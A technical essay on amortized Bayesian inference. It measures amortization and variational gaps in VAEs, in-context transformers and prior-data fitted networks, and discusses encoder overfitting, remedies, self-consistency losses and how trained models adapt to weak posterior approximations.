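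The result depends on the gold standard. On a sequence model that allows exact posterior sampling, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka replaced the exact sampler with a good approximate one and got nearly identical AIDE estimates. But if the gold standard misses the same region of the posterior as the network, the AIDE estimate will indicate that the two agree. The researchers call this an intrinsically hard problem and suggest testing the gold standard with bidirectional Monte Carlo on simulated data before using it on real data. This again assumes that the simulated data are similar enough to the real data, but now for the gold standard's accuracy to carry over rather than the network's.

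A gold standard is usually too slow to run in production, so AIDE is most useful for deciding in advance whether a fast approximation is good enough. AIDE is not yet practical for ordinary Markov chain samplers because there is no accurate way to reconstruct their paths.

### Two-sided bounds for language models

The same methods work when z is a text. Suppose we want samples from a language model, but with more probability on texts that score well on some criterion. The target distribution is the model's probability for a text times its score, divided by a normalizing constant Z. Computing Z would require summing over all possible texts, so it is intractable for the same reason as p(x). If we could bound log Z from both sides, we could bound how far any generator with computable probabilities is from the target.

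*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses sequential Monte Carlo for this. The algorithm extends many texts in parallel, weights the unfinished ones, and replaces those with low weights by copies of those with high weights. Learned "twist" functions guide the choice between unfinished texts. As in AIS, the logarithm of the estimate of Z is a stochastic lower bound on log Z. The paper adds an upper bound that requires an exact sample from the target. With both bounds, it measures the KL divergence from the target in both directions, which can be used to evaluate fine-tuned models as well as sampling methods.

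We can sometimes draw exact samples for a real question. If the criterion is a yes-or-no condition, we can generate texts until one meets it, and that text is an exact sample from the target. If one text in a thousand qualifies, this takes 1,000 attempts on average. The approach works best where inference is already easy. It would take about five artificial patients for the fever patient from the first section, but it would be hopeless for a patient with 36 positive findings, because an artificial patient would almost never have all of them.

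*Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that generate text through a continuous diffusion process, again uses simulated data. It derives the identity from the two-state example, that the width equals the sum of the two KL divergences, and applies it to texts the model generated. Each text has only one exact posterior sample, so the method estimates an average over many texts, and individual estimates may fall on the wrong side of log p(x). The paper also cautions that neither the gap nor the width applies to held-out texts without further assumptions. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams had the same difficulty in 2015, when they knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data.

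## How large are the two gaps in trained models?

The most direct measurements still come from the 2018 experiments of Cremer and colleagues. Their VAEs had a 50-dimensional code and an encoder that outputs a Gaussian with independent dimensions. After training, they ran the per-image search from the first section on training images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the simplified CIFAR-10 (3-bit CIFAR). On MNIST, the encoder's average ELBO was −92.57 nats, the search raised it to −91.23, and the estimate of log p(x) was −89.80. This gives an amortization gap of 1.34 nats and a variational gap of 1.43.

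| Training images | Variational gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Inference gap (nats) | Share due to amortization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 | 58% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 | 72% |
| MNIST, larger encoder | 1.46 | 1.11 | 2.56 | 43% |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger encoder | 3.65 | 3.09 | 6.74 | 46% |

If the true posterior were an independent Gaussian and the encoder's only mistake were to misplace the mean of each of the 50 coordinates by s posterior standard deviations, the amortization gap would be 50s²/2 nats. A gap of 1.34 nats then corresponds to s = 0.23, 4.22 nats to 0.41, and 37.47 nats to 1.22. Real errors are surely less uniform across coordinates, but an encoder that misses by more than a standard deviation in every coordinate describes the posterior quite poorly.

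The amortization share rises with the difficulty of the images, but some of the increase could come from the architecture. The CIFAR model uses convolutional networks, while the other two use plain ones with two hidden layers.

The larger encoders have 500 units per hidden layer instead of 200. On Fashion-MNIST, this cut the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but the inference gap fell by only about half as much because the variational gap rose from 3.06 to 3.65. A larger encoder cannot raise the variational gap of a fixed model, but here the decoder was trained together with the encoder and ended up with posteriors that independent Gaussians fit less well.

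### Which way the estimates err

Both biases from the previous section apply here. If the estimate of log p(x) is too low by ε nats, the measured variational gap is too small by ε. If the search stops δ nats short of the best ELBO in the family, the measured variational gap includes δ nats that belong to the amortization gap. The check with bidirectional Monte Carlo suggests that ε is at most about 0.1 nats for the two simpler datasets and 1 nat for 3-bit CIFAR, assuming real images are no harder than generated ones.

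There is no similar check on δ, but another of their results gives a hint. For an MNIST model trained without phasing in the entropy term of the ELBO, they ran the search twice, once over independent Gaussians and once over a much richer family. The first search reached −90.84 nats and the second −90.96. The richer family can reproduce any independent Gaussian, so its best member can't be worse than the best Gaussian, and the second search must have stopped at least 0.12 nats short of its optimum on average. That search had to fit the weights of several small networks for each image, whereas an independent Gaussian has only 100 parameters, so δ is probably smaller for the gaps in the table.

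On MNIST even a small δ matters. The two gaps differ by 0.09 nats, so a shortfall of 0.05 nats would be enough to make the amortization gap the larger one, and an ε of 0.1 nats would push the other way. I'd call MNIST a tie. The other two rankings are much safer. To reverse them, the estimate of log p(x) would have to be too low by more than 1.16 nats on Fashion-MNIST and more than 22 nats on 3-bit CIFAR, while any shortfall in the search only makes the amortization gap larger than it looks. (All these figures are for training images, and the gap on held-out images is a separate matter.)

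### Transformers with a known exact answer

Many newer inference networks take a whole dataset as input. The latent variable z then consists of the parameters of a statistical model, such as regression coefficients. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Researchers call this in-context inference because the dataset is placed in the transformer's context, like a prompt. These networks train on datasets simulated from a fixed model.

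In a few toy problems we know the exact posterior, so the measured error is a true gap. In one such problem, the network has to predict a hidden one-to-one mapping between symbols as its pairs are revealed one at a time. Each revealed pair rules out one answer for the next symbol, so the correct prediction is uniform over the symbols that remain. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that a transformer with 2.67 million parameters learned this almost perfectly. On 2,000 new mappings, the entropy of its predictions was off by 0.003 bits on average, and the KL divergence from the exact answer stayed below 0.01 nats. Because the network outputs a probability for each symbol, it can express any distribution over them, so there is no variational gap and the whole error is amortization gap.

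In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested transformers on a harder problem, computing the posterior over which class of rules produced the data. On one of their tasks, a transformer's probabilities were within 0.001 of the exact ones on average. On another, a transformer that only had to invert a permutation reached 100% accuracy, but one that also had to use the result in modular arithmetic reached 18.6%, against 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy doesn't measure the gap in nats, but 18.6% is low enough to show that the network hadn't learned the exact answer. So a tiny gap on one task is weak evidence of a tiny gap on another, even when the tasks look similar.

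The researchers also gave the same tasks to frontier language models. The models' answers moved in the right direction, but their calibration error was about 55 times that of the purpose-trained network. The researchers had access to only the five most probable tokens and few samples, so they treat this figure as an indication of direction, not a measurement.

Linear regression also has an exact posterior. In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures on a range of statistical models. In the two cases where it was possible, they computed a normalized sum of the two KL divergences between the approximate and true posteriors. For the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian, the networks scored between 0.017 and 0.037, compared with 44 for the prior. But for a regression with 100 coefficients, one of the networks trained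 on reverse KL scored 104.5, compared with 187 for the prior. Mittal and colleagues conclude that their networks approximate the true posterior well compared with the prior. That is true for the small problems but seems generous for the 100-coefficient regression.

We can't tell how much of the 104.5 comes from each gap. Their Gaussian family treats the regression coefficients as independent, but they usually aren't independent in the posterior, so part of the error is variational. Fitting the same family to each dataset individually would have separated the two gaps, but they did not report such a fit.

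### Comparison with posterior samples

For most models, the best available reference is a long run of a Markov chain sampler. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained a separate transformer for each of several variants of three model classes. Each transformer generates posterior samples through a flexible transformation of Gaussian noise. For 50 synthetic and 17 real datasets, they drew 1,000 samples from the transformer and compared them with samples from the exact posterior where available, and otherwise from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses gradients. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. It scores 0.5 if it can only guess and 1 if it separates the sets perfectly.

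| Model class | Data | Transformer | Best per-dataset variational fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear models | synthetic | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| | real | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Factor analysis | synthetic | 0.568 | 0.987 |
| | real | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Gaussian mixtures | synthetic | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| | real | 0.881 | 0.957 |

The amortized network comes closer to the reference than the per-dataset fits in every row, even though those fits have no amortization gap by construction. On these problems, the network's total error seems to be smaller than the error the fits make, probably through both narrow variational families and poor optimization. On the synthetic linear models, a per-dataset fit with a very flexible family did worse than a Gaussian with correlations (0.784 against 0.714), which suggests that its optimization had not converged.

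The transformer's advantage depends somewhat on the metric. On the real datasets for factor analysis, it was further from the reference than the best variational fit by the Wasserstein distance (0.583 against 0.251), which measures how far one set of samples has to move to match the other. Reuter and colleagues suspect a numerical problem in computing this distance. With 20 or 50 latent dimensions, the transformer was only about as good as the other methods. The researchers attribute this to metrics that lose sensitivity in high dimensions, but the same result would appear if the network's error grew with the number of dimensions.

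*Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (September 2026) has a much larger z. It covers models in which observations belong to groups, each with its own parameters. In three case studies, with more than 6,500 parameters in the models, the networks' results closely matched those from Stan, a standard package for Markov chain sampling. The reported comparison is of marginal posteriors, meaning the distribution of each parameter by itself. As in the fever patient example, an approximation can get every marginal right and still give the wrong probabilities for combinations of parameter values.

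*CogFormer* (2026) trains one network to handle many model configurations and compares it with networks that each handle a single one, using the same number of simulations. The marginal posteriors were very similar, but a classifier could detect differences in the joint posteriors. These differences are the extra error from amortizing over many configurations, on top of whatever gap the single-configuration networks already have.

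### What predictive scores can tell us

Mittal and colleagues mostly report predictive scores. They draw parameters from the network's output, use them to predict new data, and average the squared error. In the regression with 100 coefficients, their best transformer had an error of 28.7, compared with 18.7 for HMC and 203 for the prior.

The difference of 10 cannot be read as a gap, because a lower error does not mean that a network is closer to the posterior. The average squared error of individual draws equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions, so a network that put all its probability on the posterior mean would have a lower error than the exact posterior. In their results for the mean of a 100-dimensional Gaussian, a point estimate had a lower error (101.2) than HMC (102.4) or any of the networks (102.5 or more).

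A model can also predict well with a poor posterior over the parameters. When z was the weights of a small neural network with 25 inputs, one of the transformers reduced the prediction error from 832 under the prior to 102, close to HMC's 98. But its squared Wasserstein distance from Markov chain samples of the weights was 35.9, hardly below the prior's 36.5. Some of that distance is probably harmless, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. Mittal and colleagues call the distance a crude proxy, since the chains may not have converged.

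A predictive score does measure a gap if it is the log loss, which is minus the log-probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), such as TabPFN, use this loss. A PFN reads a table of examples and outputs a distribution over the label of a new row, without first computing a posterior over parameters. The average log loss equals the forward KL from the exact Bayesian prediction to the network's, plus a constant (*Position*, 2025). That constant is the log loss of the exact prediction, so if we know it, we can subtract it to get the gap.

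Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues measured this difference in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (October 2026). They trained a version of TabICL, a recent PFN, on tables with realistic columns and labels generated by a random neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units. For such labels, 24 Markov chains per table can approximate the exact prediction. The chains predicted slightly better than the PFN. The difference was largest for table sizes that were rare in training, which were small tables under one training scheme and large ones under another.

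The bias is similar to the one in the VAE measurements, because a finite run of the chains also falls short of the exact prediction. The measured difference is therefore a lower bound on the PFN's error. Hülskamp and colleagues note that the chains did worse than the PFN in earlier comparisons, and a reference that does worse than the PFN can't reveal a gap. As with the symbol task, a PFN for classification can output any distribution over the labels, so all of its error is amortization gap.

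### Does the gap shrink with scale?

More training data reduces the error, at least at first. *Energy-based Transport for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) finds that, for a fixed architecture, the error of its networks falls at least as fast as 1/√N with N training samples. Hülskamp and colleagues trained small PFNs on M simulated tables and found that the part of the log loss due to limited training data fell roughly as 1/M.

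Whether the rest of the gap also shrinks is harder to say, because no one can compute the exact prediction for the priors that production PFNs train on. Hülskamp and colleagues instead trained several networks independently and measured how much they disagree. For any set of networks,

average gap = gap of their averaged prediction + gain from averaging.

The gain from averaging can be observed without knowing the exact answer, but the averaged prediction's remaining gap cannot. Suppose two networks give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%. If the correct value is 70%, their average gap is 0.025 nats and averaging removes all of it. If the correct value is 90%, their average gap is 0.131 nats and averaging removes only 0.015 nats of it. The networks disagree equally in both cases, so their disagreement can reveal a gap but can't rule out a larger one that they share.

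The disagreement hardly fell beyond about 10,000 training tables. The share of real test rows on which two networks predicted different labels fell from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Increasing the network from 1.5 to 9 million parameters lowered this share from 7.5% to 5.9%. At the full size of 27.5 million parameters, averaging eight networks beat the average single network on all 51 datasets of a standard benchmark. Real tables differ from the simulated ones, which adds to the disagreement, but the small networks showed the same pattern on simulated data.

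Hülskamp and colleagues think the remaining gap occurs mostly on inputs that are rare under the prior. These inputs contribute little to the training loss, so neither more data nor a larger network does much to reduce the gap on them. If that's right, the average gap can look negligible while the gap on rare inputs stays large.

Widening the range of tasks counteracts the gains from scale. It added error in the *CogFormer* comparison, although a larger simulation budget reduced the extra error. The multilevel networks work with different numbers of groups, but typically only within the range used in training.

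The amortization gap also depends on the number of observations in each input. In the setting Young analyzes, it shrinks as measured points are added, but the error in the predictive variance may not. The exact variance depends only on the points' locations, but the network computes it from features that also include the measured values, so its estimate wrongly changes with those values. Young's bound on this error includes a term that stays the same regardless of the number of points. He suggests computing the variance from the locations alone.

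More observations also make the posterior narrower, which makes the same error in its mean more serious. *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (2026) points out that when the posterior is five times narrower, the same error in the mean equals five times as many standard deviations. For a Gaussian, the effect in nats grows by the square of that, a factor of 25. Posterior width usually shrinks as 1/√n with n observations, so if a network's error in the mean stays constant, its amortization gap grows in proportion to n.

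## Why is inference worse on data the network was not trained on?

Cremer and colleagues measured the previous section's VAE gaps on training images. The amortization gap is usually larger on new images, because training optimizes the encoder's output only for images in the training set. A large enough encoder can output nearly the best Gaussian for each training image and still output a poor one for a new image. Per-instance optimization can't fail in this way, since it fits q to each input separately.

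The decoder can overfit too, by assigning high probability to training images and too little to new ones. But log p(x) depends only on the decoder, so the encoder can do badly on new images even when the decoder does well. Either problem lowers the ELBO on new images. To find out which network is responsible, we keep the decoder fixed, refit q on the held-out images, and measure how much of the drop in the ELBO this recovers.

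Suppose the average ELBO is −90 nats on training images and −100 on held-out ones, and refitting q to each image raises these averages to −89 and −92. The amortization gap is then 1 nat on the training images and 8 on the held-out ones, so the encoder accounts for 7 nats of the 10-nat difference. The other 3 come from a lower log p(x) or a larger variational gap.

*Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (Zhang, Hayes and Barber, 2022) calls the 8 nats the "amortized inference generalization gap". The paper assumes that the encoder finds the best q for every training image, which would leave no training gap to subtract. Cremer and colleagues' encoders fell short of the best q by 1 to 37 nats, so subtracting the training gap seems safer.

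### Evidence that encoders overfit more than decoders

The importance-weighted bound, which draws its samples from the encoder, was much less accurate on test images than on training images. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder overfits. They also tracked a VAE with a 50-dimensional code during training and found that the importance-weighted bound began to fall after 200 passes through the training set, while the AIS estimate of log p(x) stayed steady.

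The decoder still did much better on images it was trained on. The AIS estimates for this VAE were 1,299 nats on training images and 991 on test images, a difference of 307 nats. (These values are positive because the pixels are continuous and p(x) is a density.) For a GAN with a code of the same size, the difference was only 21 nats. However, further training made only the VAE's encoder worse on new images, not its decoder.

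Zhang and colleagues ran the refitting test on a VAE trained on black-and-white MNIST for 1,000 passes and saved every 100. The test ELBO got worse as training went on, but it hardly changed between checkpoints when they fixed each saved decoder and retrained the encoder on the test images. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the encoder. They found that the encoder overfitted with codes of 16, 64 and 128 dimensions. Their refit trains one encoder on the whole test set instead of fitting each image separately, so it may understate the gap.

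Cremer and colleagues tracked both gaps over the course of training on Fashion-MNIST, using 100 images from the training and validation sets. They compared four VAEs:

- a standard one, with two hidden layers of 200 units in each network
- one with a larger decoder (three layers of 500 units)
- one with a larger encoder (also three layers of 500)
- one whose encoder outputs a "flow", a Gaussian passed through invertible transformations that give it a more flexible shape

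In all four cases, the variational gap was about the same on training and validation images. The posteriors of new images are apparently no harder to approximate with the variational family, so the difference in inference quality must come from the amortization gap. The encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every case. The larger decoder was more prone to overfitting, although Cremer and colleagues had found elsewhere that larger decoders have posteriors that are easier to approximate.

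The larger encoder and the flow had similar values of log p(x) on the validation images, but the larger encoder's ELBO was significantly lower. This complicates the advice to enlarge the encoder, even though doing so reduced the amortization gap on training images. The flow's result also fits poorly with the claim by Zhang and colleagues that a more flexible variational family can't by itself reduce the generalization gap. They are right that the training objective doesn't force a flexible family to do well on new images, but in this comparison the extra parameters did less harm in the flow than in the encoder. The comparison used 100 images and was reported only as a plot, so I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the difference.

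A larger encoder can also make the decoder worse. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) compared an encoder with two hidden layers of 300 units to one with three layers of 1,000, using the same decoder architecture. With the larger encoder, the inference gap on MNIST test images rose from 8.54 to 11.32 nats, and log p(x) fell from −86.93 to −87.43. Cremer and colleagues had seen no such effect on log p(x), though a drop of half a nat could easily go unnoticed in their plot.

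The 8.54-nat gap is also about three times the 2.77 nats that Cremer and colleagues measured on MNIST training images. The comparison is rough because the two VAEs differ in size and training, but it suggests that the gap measured on training images can greatly understate the gap when a network is in use.

### Making the encoder smoother

If a large encoder overfits, one remedy is to restrict it. Shu and colleagues tried two restrictions that make the encoder give similar outputs for similar images. The first adds random noise to the image before the encoder receives it, but still trains the encoder to infer the posterior of the clean image. The second caps the size of the encoder's weights.

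The table shows test results for the noise method, with noise in half of the training objective. OMNIGLOT contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, and Caltech 101 Silhouettes contains outlines of objects.

| Dataset (training images) | Encoder | log p(x) | Inference gap | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (50,000) | plain | −86.93 | 8.54 | −95.48 |
| | with noise | −86.46 | 6.34 | −92.80 |
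| OMNIGLOT (23,000) | plain | −110.32 | 12.03 | −122.35 |
| | with noise | −109.31 | 12.56 | −121.87 |
| Caltech silhouettes (4,100) | plain | −109.14 | 28.90 | −138.05 |
| | with noise | −108.64 | 23.40 | −132.04 |

The ELBO improved on all three datasets, by 6 nats on the smallest. On MNIST and Caltech, most of the improvement came from a smaller inference gap. On OMNIGLOT, the inference gap rose by half a nat, and the ELBO improved only because log p(x) rose by one nat. Capping the weights gave similar results on MNIST, with a log p(x) of −86.42 and a gap of 6.68.

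It may seem odd that a restricted encoder helps the decoder at all. For a given decoder, restricting the encoder can only increase the smallest inference gap it can reach on the training images. But a VAE trains both networks together, and its objective is

average log p(x) − smallest average KL(q||p) that any allowed encoder can reach,

with both averages over the training images. The second term acts as a penalty on decoders whose posteriors are difficult for the encoder to match. With a smooth encoder, this penalizes decoders that give similar images very different codes.

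Shu and colleagues work out what the best encoder does when its inputs are noisy. If the family contains the true posteriors and the encoder has unlimited capacity, its output for an image is a weighted average of the posteriors' parameters over the training images, and images closer to the input get more weight. (The parameters in question are the "natural" ones, which for a Gaussian with variance 1 are just the mean.)

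Suppose the code has one dimension and all posteriors have variance 1. For one training image, the average gives weight 0.8 to the image itself and 0.2 to a very similar one. If the decoder's posteriors for the two images have means 1 apart, the encoder misses the correct mean by 0.2, which adds 0.02 nats to the gap. If the means are 10 apart, it misses by 2, which adds 2 nats. An encoder without noise could match both posteriors exactly, so training it would not push the decoder to bring the two codes closer together. A new image that resembles both might then get a code that suits neither.

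The smoother encoder also affects which images the decoder learns to produce. For a fixed encoder, the best unrestricted decoder outputs an average of the training images at each code, weighted by how much probability each image's q gives to that code. The decoder can memorize a single training image at each code if the q's don't overlap, but has to blend several if they do. Blending makes it less tied to individual training images and can raise log p(x) on new ones, though with too much smoothing it would blend all of them. Shu and colleagues found that test performance first improved and then worsened as they increased the restriction, so they had to tune its strength on validation data for each dataset.

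This explains how the training gap can rise while test likelihood improves, but Shu and colleagues report gaps only for test images, so we don't know how much the training gap rose. The improvement on MNIST also may not be due entirely to a smaller amortization gap, since the variational gap may have changed along with the decoder.

### Training the encoder on generated images

Zhang and colleagues object that a restricted encoder still learns from a finite training set, so it isn't guaranteed to find the right posteriors for new images, even if the decoder matches the data distribution perfectly. They prefer to train the encoder on more images.

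Getting more training data for a photograph classifier requires someone to label more photographs, but the encoder's correct answer is the posterior under the decoder, which exists for any image, including one the decoder generated. We can therefore generate unlimited training images by drawing codes from the prior and decoding them, and train the encoder on the ELBO of each image.

To test the idea under ideal conditions, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained VAE's decoder as the true source of the data. They drew 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images from it, then trained new encoders for this decoder. An encoder trained on fresh samples did better on the test images than one trained only on the 10,000 images. This was true for both directions of KL. Reverse KL did better than forward KL, as expected when the score is the ELBO.

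In practice, the decoder is imperfect, and its samples may not look enough like real images. Zhang and colleagues therefore settled on an equal mix of generated and training images. On black-and-white MNIST, the mix beat either kind of image alone. In the main comparison, they fixed a trained decoder and continued training the encoder in different ways. The comparison included Shu and colleagues' noise method at several noise levels, and the table gives its best result on the test set.

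| Dataset | Plain encoder (bits per dimension) | Best noise level | Half generated images | Improvement from noise (nats per image) | Improvement from generated images (nats per image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.187 | 5 | 7 |
| MNIST, gray | 1.543 | 1.515 | 1.513 | 15 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.592 | 4.591 | 4.572 | 2 | 43 |

Bits per dimension are the negative ELBO in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so lower is better. The last two columns convert the differences to nats per image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so small differences per pixel value add up to much larger ones per image.

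These results are easier to interpret than Shu and colleagues' because the decoder and the variational family are the same throughout, so the variational gap can't change and all of the improvement comes from a smaller amortization gap. The two methods performed almost equally well on gray MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the noise hardly helped, and higher levels of it made the results worse. However, with the decoder fixed, this comparison can't measure the noise method's effect on the decoder, which accounted for all of the improvement on OMNIGLOT. The two remedies could also be combined, although neither group reports trying this.

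When Zhang and colleagues used their VAEs to compress images, the retrained encoder did as well on MNIST as the old encoder followed by seven gradient steps for each image, and it needed no extra time per image. (Refitting for each image as a routine fix has trade-offs of its own.)

Generated images help only if the decoder is good. For CIFAR-10, codes drawn from the prior can decode into blurry or invalid images, so Zhang and colleagues encoded training images and decoded the resulting codes instead. This keeps the generated images realistic, but presumably also close to the training set. On gray MNIST, using generated images from the start of training gave worse results than a plain VAE, probably because the decoder could not yet produce valid digits. Waiting until pass 200 gave better results than a plain VAE, but freezing the decoder first worked best. The method also requires more computation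 during training, since the decoder has to generate the images.

### Real data that the simulator would not produce

With a fixed simulator, the network can train entirely on generated data, as Morris's networks did. If simulations take little compute, the network is unlikely to overfit to particular examples. But real inputs may be unlike anything the simulator produces.

For example, a sensor might measure a quantity z with some error. In the model, z has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement x is z plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The exact posterior then has mean x/2 and variance 1/2. In simulations, x falls outside the range from −4 to 4 only 0.5% of the time. If the network learns x/2 within this range but its output levels off at 2 above it, the average gap on simulated data is small. But if a real measurement is 10, the correct posterior mean is 5, and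 the network's mean of 2 produces an amortization gap of 9 nats. More simulations would not help, because fewer than one in a trillion would produce a measurement that high.

*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) addresses this by including real data in training. The data are unlabeled in the sense that nobody knows the true z behind them. The method relies on a rearranged Bayes' rule:

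p(x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(z|x).

The left-hand side doesn't contain z, so the right-hand side must have the same value for every z. If we replace the posterior with the network's q, the right-hand side becomes the importance weight w from the section on measurement. If w varies with z, q is wrong. The self-consistency loss is the variance of log w over several values of z. Minimizing it on real inputs requires the prior, the likelihood and q, but not the true z.

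In the two-state example from that section, q = (0.5, 0.5) gives weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and the variance of log w is 0.30. With the correct q = (0.75, 0.25), both weights are 0.4 and the variance is zero. Like the ELBO, this variance doesn't require the true z, but it has the advantage of a known minimum.

Schmitt et al. and Ivanova et al. introduced self-consistency in 2024 to make training more efficient when simulators are slow. The 2025 paper applied it to inputs outside the simulated range and reported nearly unbiased posterior estimates far beyond the training distribution and a significant improvement on a denoising task. This is a much larger change than smoothing the encoder could achieve, because the network trains on the kind of inputs it would otherwise have to extrapolate to.

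One limitation of the loss is that it needs to evaluate the density q(z) many times during training, which is slow for flow matching and diffusion models. These flexible methods generate samples by gradually transforming noise, and computing a density with them requires numerical integration. The paper describes an efficient version of the loss for these methods as an open problem.

The check also needs the likelihood p(x|z). Many simulators can only produce samples, so a second network has to learn the likelihood, and the paper leaves this open for very high-dimensional data. A learned likelihood makes the check weaker, because the variance is zero whenever the two networks are consistent with each other and the prior, even if both are wrong about the real input.

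The variance also depends on which values of z are used to compute it. If they are sampled from a poor q, the importance weights can look misleadingly uniform. For q = (0.999, 0.001) in the two-state example, the variance of log w is only 0.03 if we draw z from q, but 8.4 if we weight both values equally. The samples of z should therefore come from a broader distribution than q.

Finally, self-consistency can only bring the network closer to the posterior of the assumed model. In the sensor example, it would move the network's mean from 2 to 5, which is correct if the model is correct. But suppose the true value of z was 2, and the measurement was 10 because a sensor fault added 8. The exact posterior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so the true value is more than four standard deviations from the mean, and the network's original answer was better by luck. An amortization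 gap of zero on real data means that the network gives the same posterior as exact Bayesian inference with the same simulator. Other methods are needed to guarantee that the network's intervals contain the true value under such shifts, and to detect that the simulator is wrong.

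## How does a learned model change to suit a weak inference network?

Training a model together with its approximate posterior q can move the true posterior toward q, instead of q toward the true posterior, and this can make the model wrong. Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, showed this for simple models with hidden states that change over time. The algorithm they studied needs no inference network, because it alternates between fitting q under the current parameters and updating the parameters under the current q. They still derived systematic biases in the parameters it finds.

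The bias arises because the ELBO equals log p(x) minus KL(q||p). A change to the model that lowers the log-likelihood by 0.1 nats but also lowers the KL term by 0.3 nats, by bringing the posterior closer to q, raises the ELBO by 0.2 nats, so training will make that change.

In a time series, successive hidden states usually depend on each other. If q treats them as independent, the variational gap grows with their posterior correlation, as in the earlier example with two Gaussian coordinates. So, other things being equal, training favors models in which the states depend less on each other. The best q also gets narrower as the correlation grows, and Turner and Sahani warn that the uncertainty can appear smallest where the approximation is worst.

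They also found, to their surprise, that a simpler family can cause less bias than a richer one. An equation from Rohleff and Schropp helps explain this. Where the ELBO is highest, the log-likelihood and the variational gap have the same slope with respect to the model's parameters. The bias therefore depends on how fast the gap changes with the parameters, not on its size. For example, a constant gap of 5 nats causes no bias, while a gap of half a nat that varies with the parameters does.

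### A model that learns to ignore a disease

The fever example shows how much a learned model can change to suit a weak inference network. Suppose we know that diseases A and B each occur in 10% of patients and that A always causes a fever. We want to learn c, the probability that B causes one. The true value is 1, so 19% of patients have a fever. The model gives a fever probability of 0.1 + 0.09c, so maximum likelihood recovers c = 1.

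Now suppose we maximize the ELBO instead, with a q that treats the diseases as independent. For patients without a fever, this q can match the posterior exactly, because A is certainly absent. For patients with a fever, the best q makes A certain and leaves B at 10%, which gives an ELBO of log 0.1 whatever the value of c. The average ELBO is therefore

0.19 log 0.1 + 0.81 log(0.9 − 0.09c),

and it is highest at c = 0.

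| c | Average log p(x) | Average gap | Average ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true value) | −0.486 | 0.122 | −0.608 |
| 0 (chosen by the ELBO) | −0.523 | 0 | −0.523 |

In the trained model, B never causes a fever. Its inference is perfect, with a gap of zero for every patient, but it gives a fever patient a 10% probability of having B, when the correct figure is 53%.

In this version we could still notice the error, since the model predicts a fever in 10% of patients and 19% have one. If the model can also learn how common A is, the fever rate no longer reveals the error. With A at 19% and c = 0, the model predicts the right number of fevers, its gap is zero, and no other model has a higher ELBO. On data about fevers alone, it has the same likelihood as the true model, but its ELBO is 0.122 nats per patient higher, so maximizing the ELBO favors the wrong model.

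### Evidence from image models

Cremer and colleagues tested whether VAEs adapt in this way. They trained one VAE with an encoder that outputs independent Gaussians, and another with an "auxiliary flow", a much more flexible family. With each trained decoder, they then searched for the best independent Gaussian for every image. The table shows how far that Gaussian's ELBO falls below log p(x), with and without a training technique called entropy annealing.

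| Dataset | Family used in training | Annealing | log p(x) | Gap of the best independent Gaussian (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | independent Gaussian | yes | −89.80 | 1.43 |
| | auxiliary flow | yes | −88.94 | 24.60 |
| | independent Gaussian | no | −89.82 | 1.02 |
| | auxiliary flow | no | −89.52 | 2.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | independent Gaussian | yes | −97.47 | 3.06 |
| | auxiliary flow | yes | −97.41 | 35.05 |
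| | independent Gaussian | no | −102.56 | 1.29 |
| | auxiliary flow | no | −102.88 | 2.92 |

With annealing, the MNIST decoder trained with Gaussians has posteriors that a Gaussian fits to within 1.43 nats. For the decoder trained with a flow, the best Gaussian has a gap of 24.6 nats. Both decoders were trained on the same digits, so the difference comes from the variational family used in training. On 3-bit CIFAR, the two gaps are 14.75 and 41.06 nats.

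The adaptation barely reduced the likelihood. On training images, the Gaussian-trained decoder's log-likelihood is 0.86 nats lower on MNIST, 0.06 lower on Fashion-MNIST, and 3.7 higher on 3-bit CIFAR (each number seems to come from a single model). So there must be many decoders that explain the images about equally well but have very different posteriors, and training arrives at one that suits the encoder.

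A linear decoder can adapt in this way without any loss of likelihood. Suppose the code has two coordinates with a standard Gaussian prior. The decoder multiplies them by the columns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), adds the results, and adds noise of variance 0.1. The two columns point in similar directions, so the coordinates are correlated in the posterior (−0.73), and the best Gaussian approximation with independent coordinates has a gap of 0.38 nats. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, the columns become perpendicular and the gap is zero. Rotation doesn't change the prior, so the rotated decoder gives every x the same probability as before.

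Such a rotation does no harm if we only want to generate images. But if the two original coordinates stood for two real causes, each new coordinate mixes both, and anyone who reads the codes as causes will be misled.

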